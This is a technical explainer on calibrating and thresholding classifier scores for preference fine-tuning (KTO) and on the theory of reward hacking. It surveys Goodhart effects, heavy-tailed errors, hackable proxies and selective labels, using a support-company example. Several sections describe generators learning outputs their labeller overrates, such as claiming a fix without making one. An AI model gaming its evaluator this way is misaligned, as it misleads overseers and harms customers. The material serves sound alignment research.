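Some scores between 0 and 1 are far from actual frequencies. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, used language models to label 1.25 million news comments that human raters had already judged. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave 57.0% of the comments a probability above 0.5 of being toxic, while the human raters had called 7.6% toxic. Qwen is a general-purpose model that had not been trained on these ratings, and a classifier fitted to recorded outcomes should do much better. However, developers often change the mix of their training data in ways that make even a well-fitted classifier's scores misleading.

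When an outcome is rare, researchers can raise the share of positive examples in a classifier's training data. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a classifier at Meta to predict whether a chatbot's message would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to it. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, so the researchers raised the share of these messages to 10% of the training data to give the classifier enough positive examples.

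The effect on the scores is easiest to see in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Let $\pi$ be the *base rate*, the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs, and $\pi'$ the share in the training data. If developers pick examples at random within each class, resampling multiplies the odds for every message by the same factor:

$$k = \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

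For Meta's figures the odds go from 1 in 999 to 1 in 9, so $k = 111$. A classifier that fits the resampled data perfectly therefore overstates the odds of a heart 111 times. To recover the true probability $p$ from a score $s$, divide the odds by $k$ again:

$$p = \frac{s}{s + k(1-s)}.$$

| Score after resampling | True probability of a heart |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.9% |
| 0.90 | 7.5% |
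| 0.99 | 47% |

A message that scores 0.5 has less than a 1% chance of getting a heart. Meta never used 0.5 as a threshold. Han and colleagues used the scores as a continuous reward, so the threshold here is only an illustration. It would also have labelled few of their replies as desirable. Before training for hearts, the average score on their fixed set of prompts was 0.022, and because scores can't be negative, at most 4.4% of the replies can have scored 0.5 or higher.

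Correcting the scores and then setting the threshold at a true probability of 0.5 would be worse, because almost no message is more likely than not to get a heart. For a rare outcome, "much more likely than usual" is a more useful standard than "likely". On the resampled scale, a score of 0.5 corresponds to about nine times the average chance of a heart, which might be a sensible threshold, but the developer should know that this is what 0.5 means. Under the cost rule, this threshold treats a false "undesirable" as 111 times as bad as a false "desirable".

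Another common practice is to train the classifier on equal numbers of successes and failures, which makes a score of 0.5 correspond to the base rate. If 85% of support replies solve the problem, a reply scoring 0.5 then has an 85% chance of solving it. Labelling every reply below 0.5 as undesirable therefore penalises many that would have worked.

Resampling leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it does no harm when developers only compare replies. Later training can also distort a model's probabilities. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with a language model that predicted what would happen when a simulated robot arm pushed a cube past an object it should not touch. Its risk estimates were off by 2.4 percentage points on average. They then trained it on truthful comparisons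 of which of two described outcomes was closer to what happened, using the Bradley-Terry objective common in reward modelling. This moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the simulated cases for the situation being predicted.

The robot carried out a push only if the estimated danger was below a fixed threshold. With the old threshold, the retrained model's inflated estimates led it to reject safe pushes. Utility per decision was 3.2 points lower (a certain success is worth 100) than with a model trained on the same comparisons with an objective suited to them. Choosing a new threshold recovered the loss, because the model still ranked situations well enough. Shi and colleagues call this a calibration loss, as opposed to a ranking loss. They also point out that choosing the new threshold required true outcomes, which comparisons were supposed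 to make unnecessary. The support company has true outcomes and should use its held-back tickets to check the threshold every time it retrains the labeller, although those tickets only show how well the scores fit the old replies.

### What the cut does to training

Cutting the scores at a threshold removes the difference between a confident label and a marginal one. Suppose the company could send each reply to many customers and train on the real outcomes, with equal KTO weights. A reply with a 51% chance of success would get the desirable label 51% of the time and the undesirable label 49% of the time, for an average push of $0.51 - 0.49 = 0.02$. A reply with a 99% chance would get an average push of 0.98. After a cut at 0.5, both get a push of 1, so the first reply counts about 50 times as much as it would if trained on real outcomes. A reply with a 49% chance gets a push of $-1$.

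*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the cost of this on a task where a model draws a box around an object in a photograph. The score is the overlap with the correct box, from 0 to 1. The columns show the share of images on which the trained model reached each level of overlap:

| Reward used in training | At least 0.5 | At least 0.75 | At least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if overlap passes 0.5 | 78% | 30% | 2% |
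| 1 if overlap passes 0.75 | 78% | 63% | 24% |
| Continuous overlap | 78% | 63% | 39% |

Models trained with a threshold learned to meet it and did much worse at stricter ones. The continuous run also used a different training algorithm, but the pattern in the first two rows doesn't depend on that. Overlap is a true score, but a classifier's score can be wrong. When a classifier scores one reply 0.90 and another 0.99, the difference may be real or an error, and training a generator on the raw scores will favour the higher-scoring reply either way.

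Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for coarser scores in *Discretizing Reward Models*. They used a popular reward model to score answers to the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Novak Djokovic scored −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles that year. Jack Sock, who won nothing, scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah. They propose running the reward model several times with small random parts switched off to estimate how uncertain each score is, then giving the same reward to replies whose scores are indistinguishable. In one test, they built a reward model that favoured hedging words such as "possibly" as well as correct answers. Training on its raw scores produced heavy hedging and worse answers, and training on the grouped scores reduced both problems.

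Cutting at the median worked much less well than grouping. On a set of prompts with several right answers, the raw scores of one reward model separated good replies from bad in 99.2% of comparisons. Grouping lowered this to 97.4%, and the median cut lowered it to 67.6%. If six of eight answers are right, as in the Wimbledon example, a median cut must put at least two right answers in the lower half.

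Coarse labels help when the cut falls in a real gap between good and bad outputs. In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026), a vision-language model scored 2,000 clips of an agent playing a simple grid game, and the scores clustered around 0.40 and 0.55. A cut at 0.5 separated successes from failures better than the other cuts tested. When these labels determined which experiences the agent trained on most, it reached 80% success after about 357,000 steps, compared with 537,000 using the raw scores. Each method had only three runs, and this was not preference fine-tuning, but the result shows that 0.5 can be a good threshold when it is chosen after looking at the distribution of scores.

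**Easy and hard prompts.** A cut at 0.5 failed to pick out the better reply to either the billing dispute (0.22 and 0.41) or the password question (0.78 and 0.93). Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models*, work out where the cut should have been. If the aim is to maximise a reward $R$ with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible generator makes an output more likely than the reference model does exactly when its reward exceeds

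$$\tau^*(x) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[e^{R(x,y)/\beta}\right].$$

The threshold $\tau^*$ is a kind of average of the rewards available for a prompt, weighted towards the higher ones. With a large $\beta$ it approaches the ordinary average, and with a small $\beta$ it approaches the maximum. Suppose the reference model writes each of the two replies half the time, the score is the reward, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Then $\tau^*$ is about 0.35 for the billing dispute and 0.88 for the password question, so the better reply to each customer passes and the worse one does not. No single threshold can do this for both pairs. Calculating $\tau^*$ exactly is impossible in practice because it requires every reply the model could write, but several samples per prompt give an estimate.

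When every reply to a prompt gets the same label, the generator learns little from that prompt. In the first step of KTO on the generator's own samples, the updates from those replies cancel on average, because the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to one. Any remaining effect depends on which replies the company happened to sample. On an easy prompt, those few replies gain probability at the expense of others just as good.

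Labels based on user reactions could reflect the conversation more than the reply. Han and colleagues found that heart reactions clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often left them as a conversation ended. To test whether a classifier trained on single ratings could still pick the better of two replies, they trained one on a public set of preference pairs, keeping one random reply from each pair. Its accuracy was only 3% lower than with complete pairs. This is encouraging, but the test left out the main difficulty, which is that some prompts attract more positive labels than others. Because they chose each reply at random, every prompt was equally likely to have a positive label, so the classifier could not learn to predict the label from the prompt alone.

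If training works, more replies pass a fixed threshold each round, leaving fewer undesirable examples. Suppose 600 of 1,000 replies pass in the first round, 850 in the second and 970 in the third. To keep KTO's recommended balance between the classes, each of the third round's 30 undesirable examples must carry 22 to 32 times the weight of a desirable one, which amplifies the effect of any wrong labels among them.

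*Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) reports problems with both low and high thresholds. The task was to estimate a person's preferences, and an answer earned a reward of 1 if its similarity to the truth passed a threshold. Below 0.80, nearly every answer earned the reward, so it no longer separated good answers from poor ones. At 0.95, so few answers earned it that the model hardly learned, and its final score was 4.33, compared with 55.33 at 0.85. Part of that difference may reflect a stricter final test. The company could raise its threshold each round, for instance to the median of the current replies, but it would then label half of them undesirable however good they had become.

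### Using more of the score

Weighting each example by the labeller's confidence preserves that information. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggested this for KTO but did not specify the threshold or the weights. If the scores are calibrated and the classes have equal weight, the arithmetic above gives a threshold of 0.5 and a weight of $|2p - 1|$ for each reply. The average push then equals the one that real outcomes would produce, which is 0.02 at a score of 0.51 and 0.98 at 0.99. Bai and colleagues use the gentler weight $1 + c\,|s - \tau|$, where $s$ is the score, $\tau$ is the threshold and $c$ is 5. For the company's scores, this weight would be 1.05 at 0.51 and 3.45 at 0.99, so doubtful examples would still count for a good deal. Neither kind of weighting solves the problem of easy prompts.

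Ranking replies to the same prompt gives labels that don't depend on an absolute threshold. *Humanline* (2025) takes this approach for versions of DPO and KTO that train on fresh outputs, building preference pairs from a reward model's scores. KTO can then treat the preferred reply as desirable and the other as undesirable. As with DPO, the drawback is that the best of several bad replies counts as good. The company could reduce this problem by also requiring the preferred reply to reach a minimum score.

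Developers who rank replies often require a minimum margin as well, since a gap of 0.01 is mostly noise. The same margin means different things at different points on the scale. Suppose two replies have calibrated scores $p_w$ and $p_l$ and succeed or fail independently. If exactly one succeeds, the chance that it is the higher scorer is

$$\frac{p_w(1-p_l)}{p_w(1-p_l) + p_l(1-p_w)}.$$

This chance is 60% for scores of 0.55 and 0.45 and 92% for scores of 0.99 and 0.89, although the gap is 0.10 in both cases. A given margin in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, corresponds to the same chance wherever the scores lie. Resampling also leaves this margin unchanged, because it adds the same constant to every log-odds score.

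If the company trusts the ranking of its scores but not their values, it can set the threshold so that the share of replies labelled desirable matches the base rate. If it knows that 70% of replies solve the problem, it labels the top-scoring 70% desirable. The numbers of false "desirable" and false "undesirable" labels are then equal. The method assumes that new replies succeed as often as the old ones, which becomes less true as the generator improves. Moving the threshold also changes only how many replies get each label, so it cannot remove a bias in the scores. Yue and Vance found, for example, that language models wrongly treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Claude Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article". Even when each model flagged only as many comments as the human raters did, all seven flagged harmless comments with four or more such words 3.3 to 5.1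 times as often as harmless comments with none.

### Discarding the middle

The company can also use two cut-offs and discard the replies that score between them. If either kind of wrong label carries a loss of 1 and discarding an example carries a loss of $d$, a label is worth keeping when its chance of being wrong is below $d$. With $d = 0.2$, the company labels replies above 0.8 desirable and replies below 0.2 undesirable, and discards the rest. If a false "desirable" label carries a loss of 4 instead, the upper cut-off rises to 0.95 and the lower one stays at 0.2.

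*Less Data, Better Alignment* tests this idea with a KTO-based method called DMAPO. Three copies of the language model Qwen3-8B mark each reply from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factuality and one for conciseness. A fourth copy looks for flaws and can deduct up to 0.15 from the marks. To be kept, a reply must meet the same cut-off described earlier on all three marks, either 7 for desirable or 4 for undesirable, and the variance of its marks must be below 2.5. Of 54,236 replies written by Mistral-7B-Instruct, 951 qualified as desirable and 920 as undesirable.

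The researchers trained Mistral on these and on several alternatives. MT-Bench consists of 80 multi-turn questions, with GPT-4o marking the answers out of 10:

| Examples given to KTO | Number | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 7.41 |
| Full method, 3.45% kept | 1,871 | 7.50 |
| No agreement test | 4,297 | 7.24 |
| No agreement test, random subset | 1,871 | 7.20 |
| No deduction for flaws | 2,043 | 7.24 |
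| Looser selection, 20% kept | 10,847 | 7.15 |
| Looser selection, 5% kept | 2,712 | 7.25 |
| Stricter selection, 1% kept | 542 | 7.18 |

Up to a point, stricter selection gave better results with less data. But every version except the full method left Mistral worse than it started, and the full method's gain was only 0.09. Results on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, give firmer support. The full method raised IFEval accuracy from 52.7% to 57.3%, compared with 53.6% without the agreement test. When the researchers repeated the procedure with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its MT-Bench score fell from 7.85 to 7.80.

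The effect of the agreement test is also hard to explain. When all three marks lie between 7 and 10, or all between 1 and 4, their variance can reach 2.5 only if there is a mark near each end of the range. Yet the test removed more than half of the 4,297 replies that had passed the cut-offs, even though the median variance across all candidates was zero. Discarding unclear cases plausibly helps, but these ablations are weak evidence for any particular rule.

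An outcome classifier can use the same approach, but its cut-offs have a clearer meaning than marks of 7 and 4. If its scores are calibrated, at most 10% of the replies scoring above 0.9 will be wrongly labelled. It also lacks an equivalent of the three evaluators, which judged different qualities. The company could train several classifiers and keep the replies on which they agree, but classifiers trained on the same tickets are likely to make the same mistakes. Some outcomes also depend so much on luck or on the customer that few scores are extreme. If no reply to a billing dispute scores above 0.6, an upper cut-off of 0.8 leaves no desirable examples of how to handle one.

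Discarding replies with middling scores can also concentrate the mistakes that the labeller makes with high confidence. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 replies are bad but score above 0.95. If the company keeps only the 250 replies with the most extreme scores, and all 50 bad ones are among them, their share of the data rises from 5% to 20%.

### Comparisons of different cut-offs

No published study appears to vary a single cut-off on one classifier's scores while holding KTO fixed. DMAPO used KTO but changed a selection rule built on several evaluators. Bai and colleagues varied a single cut-off with a different loss, essentially the unshifted classifier loss described with BCO plus their confidence weights. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 on images scored by how often people had preferred them in comparisons, cutting at different percentiles of those scores. ImageReward,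 a reward model for pictures, then rated the results on three sets of prompts:

| Cut-off percentile | Pick-a-Pic | PartiPrompts | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 10th | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 30th | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 50th | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 70th | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 90th | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Every cut-off improved on the starting model, but the 30th and 50th percentiles worked best. Bai and colleagues explain that a very low cut-off lets in many weak positives, while a high one leaves too few positives. However, the 90th percentile did best on two of the three sets when rated by another scorer, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. The percentiles are also not exact. In the main experiment, a cut-off described as the median labelled only about a quarter of the images desirable, perhaps because many had the same score.

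These results support setting a moderate threshold relative to the distribution of scores, and that threshold may be far from 0.5. A company could test this for its own labeller by fine-tuning copies of the generator with two or three different thresholds and comparing their replies to real tickets.

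## Theory of why a generator drifts towards its labeller's errors

Moving the threshold changes how many replies pass, but if a labeller mistakes some kind of bad reply for a good one, it will often still pass those replies at the new threshold. A generator trained on the labels then learns to write more of them, along with more good replies. Whether the bad replies eventually crowd out the good ones depends on a few conditions.

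### Selection keeps what the labeller overrates

A reply can score highly because it is good or because the labeller overrates it, so selecting for high scores also selects for overrated replies. Economists call this the winner's curse. In an auction for something of uncertain value, the highest bidder has often overestimated the value and pays too much. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to generating several replies and keeping the one with the highest score.

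Suppose a reply's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 10 replies will then score about 2.2 above average, of which 1.1 is real quality and 1.1 is error. The best of 100 will score about 3.5 above average, again half quality and half error. As the pool grows, the labeller overrates the winner by more, but the winner also gets better, so overrating doesn't have to make the generator worse. The generator gets worse when the highest-scoring replies are worse than those with merely good scores.

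### An example with three types of output

Suppose 30% of a generator's outputs are good, and the labeller passes 80% of them. Another 69% are bad in ordinary ways, and it passes 10% of those. The last 1% are bad in a way that the labeller misreads, and it passes them all. In each round, the generator learns to reproduce exactly the mix of types that passed:

| Round | Good | Ordinary bad | Misread bad | Pass rate |
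|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 30% | 69% | 1% | 32% |
| 1 | 75% | 22% | 3% | 65% |
| 2 | 92% | 3% | 5% | 79% |
| 3 | 93.5% | 0.4% | 6% | 81% |
| 5 | 91% | under 0.1% | 9% | 82% |
| 10 | 76% | under 0.1% | 24% | 85% |
| 20 | 26% | under 0.1% | 74% | 95% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of good to ordinary bad outputs by 8, because 80% of good outputs pass and only 10% of ordinary bad ones do. It also multiplies the ratio of misread to good outputs by 1.25. Ordinary bad outputs nearly disappear within three rounds. Misread outputs gain on good ones more slowly, but outnumber them by round 16. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see improvement in every round.

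The misread type comes to dominate only because the labeller passes it more often than the good type. If the labeller passed 80% of both, the ratio of misread to good outputs would stay at 1 to 30, and the good share would level off at about 97%. If it passed 80% of the good outputs but only 70% of the misread ones, the misread outputs would gradually disappear.

Testing the labeller's accuracy before training would barely reveal the problem. The labeller classifies 86.1% of the starting outputs correctly, and would classify 87.0% correctly if it treated the misread 1% like other bad outputs. On a test of 1,000 outputs, chance alone typically moves the result by about a percentage point. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same point about language models used as judges, where a class of mistakes can be too rare to affect an ordinary accuracy check and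 still dominate after optimisation. The support company's check could be even weaker because it uses old tickets, and human agents may never have written the kind of reply that the labeller misreads.

The example simplifies real fine-tuning in two ways. It moves the generator all the way towards the outputs that passed, while real fine-tuning usually moves it only part of the way. It also keeps each type's pass rate fixed, so 20% of good outputs fail in every round. If the generator only repeated the exact outputs that had passed, a real classifier would pass them all again, and the good share would stay at 75% from round 1 onwards. A real generator is between these two cases, because it writes new outputs that resemble the ones that passed. It might also learn which good outputs pass, which would raise their pass rate above 80% and slow the fall in the good share.

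Nothing in the example holds the generator near its starting point, either. After $k$ rounds, each type's share is proportional to its starting share times its pass rate to the power $k$. The same mix maximises the average logarithm of the pass rate under a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 1/k$. A penalty of strength 1/3 would therefore keep the generator at the round 3 mix, which is its best, however long training continued, but finding that value requires true scores.

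Mixing in known good examples also helps. Suppose a share $w$ of each round's training data consists of old replies that really solved the customer's problem. Once ordinary bad outputs are gone and while misread ones are still rare, the misread share is multiplied by about $(1-w)/0.8$ each round, so it shrinks if $w$ is above 20%. With $w$ at 10%, it levels off at half of all outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a model where users' tastes also change in response to what they see. Retraining only on outputs that users selected amplifies early advantages until one type dominates, while adding enough reference data leads to a single stable mix.

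*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives proofs about repeated generation, filtering and retraining for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. The verifier has its own estimate of the relationship and accepts data points that lie close enough to it. In the short term, filtering can improve the fitted model by removing random variation. In the long term, the model converges on the verifier's estimate, including any bias. Making the verifier stricter changes how quickly the model converges, but not the estimate it converges on.

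The short-term gain can be large. Yi and colleagues trained a small image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own filtered outputs. The digits became clearer and more realistic, while retraining without a filter badly degraded them. A labeller with more information than the generator can therefore improve it substantially before the labeller's errors become the limit. More training does not reliably overcome that limit, and *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that systematic verifier errors can make performance level off or collapse.

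### Why outcome classifiers are exposed

A classifier learns whatever predicts the outcome in its training data, whether or not it causes the outcome. Suppose support agents write "I've corrected this on our side" only after fixing a customer's account. Nearly all tickets with that sentence end as solved, so the classifier learns to score it highly, and on old tickets those scores are accurate. A language model can write the same sentence without fixing anything, and the high score is then wrong only because a model wrote the sentence instead of an agent.

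This is harmless when people use the score only to forecast. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* reports a common view among builders of risk assessments that a useful predictor needs no causal link to the outcome. Training a generator on the score is different because it changes the predictor itself. The generator may learn to produce signs of success more easily than success itself. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list length, deferential formatting and an authoritative tone among the traits that earn high scores without making an answer correct. Some such traits do help. Numbered steps, for example, might make instructions easier to follow, in which case rewarding them would improve replies. Ticket records alone may not show which traits are useful.

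The labeller was also trained on outcomes only for outputs that somebody used, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes it from experience with a small-loans company, which knew whether approved applicants repaid but not whether those it refused would have. If 20% of all applicants had been refused by the loan officers but would be accepted by a model, the records would be consistent with all of them defaulting or with none. Medicine has the same problem when doctors establish a diagnosis only for the patients they choose to test (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026).

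At the support company, agents deleted drafts they recognised as wrong before any customer saw them, so the labeller has no record of those drafts failing. A chemistry laboratory has a similar gap in its data if its chemists never made molecules they expected to be unstable. Giving more weight to rare cases can correct for some selection, but not if nobody ever used that kind of output. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that when experts all reject the same cases, a model can only extrapolate to them, and may do so wrongly. Decisions made for unrecorded reasons cause a further problem, which *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) analyses formally. If agents offered refunds only after checking an account history that the labeller can't see, the labeller may learn that offering a refund solves problems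 for everyone.

Finally, the old tickets contain no replies from the new generator. Wang and colleagues argue that strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality can dominate the score. Outcomes from real customers would help with all three problems, but only if the company sent customers some replies it would normally hold back.

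### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a developer can safely raise a proxy score without checking the true one. Write $J(\pi)$ for a generator's average score. They call a proxy *hackable* if there are two generators, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

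Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would then look like progress and make things worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) proves that almost every proxy score is hackable if the generator may give its outputs any probabilities. A proxy is hackable if some change to the generator raises the proxy score but lowers the true score. The only exceptions are when the two scores rank all generators identically, or when one of the scores is the same for every generator. The result still holds if only generators with nearly the highest proxy score are considered. The proof covers settings with finitely many situations and actions.

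Even a labeller that ranks every reply correctly can fail this test. Suppose an excellent reply has a true score of 1, an adequate one 0.6 and a useless one 0, while the labeller gives them 1, 0.4 and 0. A generator that always writes adequate replies averages 0.6 on the true score and 0.4 on the labeller's. One that writes excellent and useless replies equally often averages 0.5 on both. The labeller therefore scores the second generator higher, even though its true average is lower.

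If the developer is choosing among a fixed, finite set of generators, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist, although they may be hard to find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for two of the rooms is safe, because cleaning fewer rooms never earns it more reward. If it were rewarded only for the attic, it would prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both of the other rooms.

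As Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, their definition is strict, and a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. The second generator in the reply example is possible in principle, but training might never approach it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test. It starts with a proxy that correlates with the true score on a base generator's outputs, and counts the proxy as hackable if optimising it fully would produce a generator with a lower true score than the base. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict definition. In the three-type example, the correlation between passing and being good starts at a respectable 0.68, but full optimisation would leave no good outputs, so the labeller is hackable by this test too. The generator is still far better after ten rounds than it was at the start, but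 by twenty rounds it is worse than at the start.

### Extreme scores and the KL penalty

Developers often rely on the KL penalty to limit this kind of damage. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this protection depends on how common extreme errors are. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper defines the proxy score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true score and $X$ is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

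With a heavy-tailed score, a generator can raise its average by producing an extremely high scorer once in a while and leaving everything else unchanged. Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$ in one case and $e^{-t}$ in another. Each row of this table adds at least about 1 to the average score, and the entries show the KL divergence it requires:

| Change to the generator | Heavy tail, $t^{-3}$ | Light tail, $e^{-t}$ |
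|---|---|---|
| 1% of outputs score above 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 0.01% of outputs score above 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

When the labeller's score is heavy-tailed, the KL divergence needed to raise its average shrinks towards zero as the generator relies on more extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, some generator reaches an average as high as you like while staying as close as you like to the reference model. If the true score is light-tailed, such a generator can do almost no better on it than the reference model, because it has hardly changed. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem shows that such generators exist, but they note that training may not find one.

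They also prove a reassuring result. If the true score and the error are both light-tailed, the two are independent, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the best generator's true quality grow without limit. Independence matters a great deal here. In one of their examples, true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the labeller is exact except for middling replies, to which it adds large random errors. Its scores are right on average at every level of quality. But the highest scores go mostly to middling replies with lucky errors, so raising the cut-off doesn't keep improving quality. (They give the limit as 0. It should be 1, the top of the middling range, which still supports their point.)

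Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for high-scoring strings of text. Making a chat model produce the highest-scoring string they found 1% of the time would take a KL divergence of about 13 but raise its average reward by less than 0.03. Catastrophic Goodhart therefore seems unlikely for reward models like these. Other researchers have measured true scores falling during training, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that real errors are often linked to low quality, contrary to the independence assumption.

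A score that is a probability between 0 and 1 can't have a heavy tail, so the support company avoids the catastrophic result as long as it trains on the probability itself. Training on log-odds would remove the limit, since log-odds have no maximum. The three-type example shows that bounded scores can still lead to a decline.

Wahi shows that if the labeller's error always lies within an interval of width $M$, and the generator is at KL divergence $d$ from the reference model, the generator's average error can differ from the reference model's by at most $M\sqrt{d/2}$. When both scores run from 0 to 1, $M$ is at most 2, so at a divergence of 0.02 the change is at most 0.2. At a divergence of 10, the level at which Ziegler and colleagues held their sentiment model, the limit is about 4.5, which is uninformative because the average error can never exceed 1.

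A generator further from the reference model isn't always worse. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, one of which the labeller overrates. A generator that moves away from the overrated output can reach a divergence of 0.28 while its average error falls, whereas moving towards that output increases the error at a divergence of only 0.013.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

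Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study how different errors affect policy gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. Their theory covers one prompt and a simplified generator, with exact calculations instead of random samples. It is also relevant to binary labels, because the first step of KTO on the generator's own samples, with equal weights, is a policy gradient step with a reward of $+1$ for desirable outputs and $-1$ for undesirable ones.

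In the simplest version of their model, where learning about one output says nothing about any other, each output has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The logit for output $y$ changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $r(y)$ is the proxy score and $\bar r$ is the generator's current average.

**Harmless errors.** If an output's score is too high but still below average, the generator will usually still learn to produce it less often. For example, scoring a useless reply 0.1 instead of 0 would have little effect. Errors on very rare outputs also matter little at first, because an output's logit changes more slowly when its probability is low. If each type in the earlier example is treated as a single output with its pass rate as its score, the logit for good outputs would initially rise about 21 times as fast as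 the logit for misread ones. In the table, the misread type gained on the good type from the first round, so the table probably exaggerates the early danger under this kind of training.

That protection is temporary. Shang and colleagues prove that errors stay negligible for a given length of training if they are rare enough at the start, but they must start far rarer for the guarantee to last twice as long. A blind spot can also grow faster if its outputs resemble good ones, because training that makes the good outputs more likely also makes the similar bad ones more likely.

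A labeller's error is most obviously harmful when it scores a bad output above the best one, because full optimisation then favours the bad output, as in the three-type example. A smaller error can also do harm. If the labeller scores a bad output above average but below the best one, and the generator already writes the bad output more often than the best one, training may concentrate on the bad output and stall there for a long time.

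**Helpful errors.** The same effect means that underrating a mediocre output can help. In one simulation, the correct scores were 1 for the best output, 0.8 for a mediocre one and $-1$ for all the others. With these scores, the generator first concentrated on the mediocre output, which was more common, and stopped improving. When the researchers scored that output $-1$ instead, the generator moved directly to the best one. The rarer the best output was at the start, the more time this saved. For the support company, the mediocre output might be a polite request for more details, which is often acceptable but rarely the best reply.

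This may help explain why a labeller's accuracy is a poor guide to its value in training. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models, using another reward model to stand in for the true score. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the improvement it produced was below 0.4, and in some settings negative. Ignoring errors that were unlikely to do harm according to their theory usually strengthened the correlation, but it stayed below 0.4.

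### Is decline inevitable?

Wang and colleagues call reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks" because a single score must leave out some of what people value. But such a score can still rank outputs correctly for a particular task. Wahi gives the simplest case, a labeller that adds the same amount to every true score. Every score is then wrong, but the best output still scores highest.

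Khalaf and colleagues describe four paths that true quality can take as selection gets stronger. With best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs, the path depends on how true quality varies with the labeller's score:

| From low scores to high scores, true quality | As $n$ grows, true quality |
|---|---|
| rises throughout | keeps improving |
| rises, then falls | usually improves, then declines |
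| falls, then rises | usually declines, then improves |
| falls throughout | declines from the start |

The word "usually" allows for a turn so close to one end of the range that only one of the two phases appears.

Khalaf and colleagues also state that for any bounded true score, quality changes direction at most once as $n$ grows, which is too strong. Suppose true quality is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the labeller's score and for the top 0.01%, and 0 for the rest. Average quality rises from 0.40 with one sample to 0.60 with the best of three, falls below 0.01 with the best of 60, and climbs to 0.63 with the best of 10,000. Their claim does hold when true quality changes direction at most once as the labeller's score rises, which may often be approximately true. A developer who finds one peak can't be sure it is the only one.

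Wahi's five-output example shows how much depends on where the errors fall:

| Output | Starting share | True score | Labeller A | Labeller B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Average true quality starts at 0.31. Labeller A overrates only two rare outputs, so choosing its top-rated output from eight samples raises true quality to 0.68. With thousands of samples, output e nearly always wins and quality falls towards 0.10. Labeller B overrates the most common output, and choosing its higher-rated output from even two samples lowers quality to 0.18. Ordinary testing would be much more likely to reveal labeller B's error, because that error affects half of all outputs.

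### What a hard threshold changes

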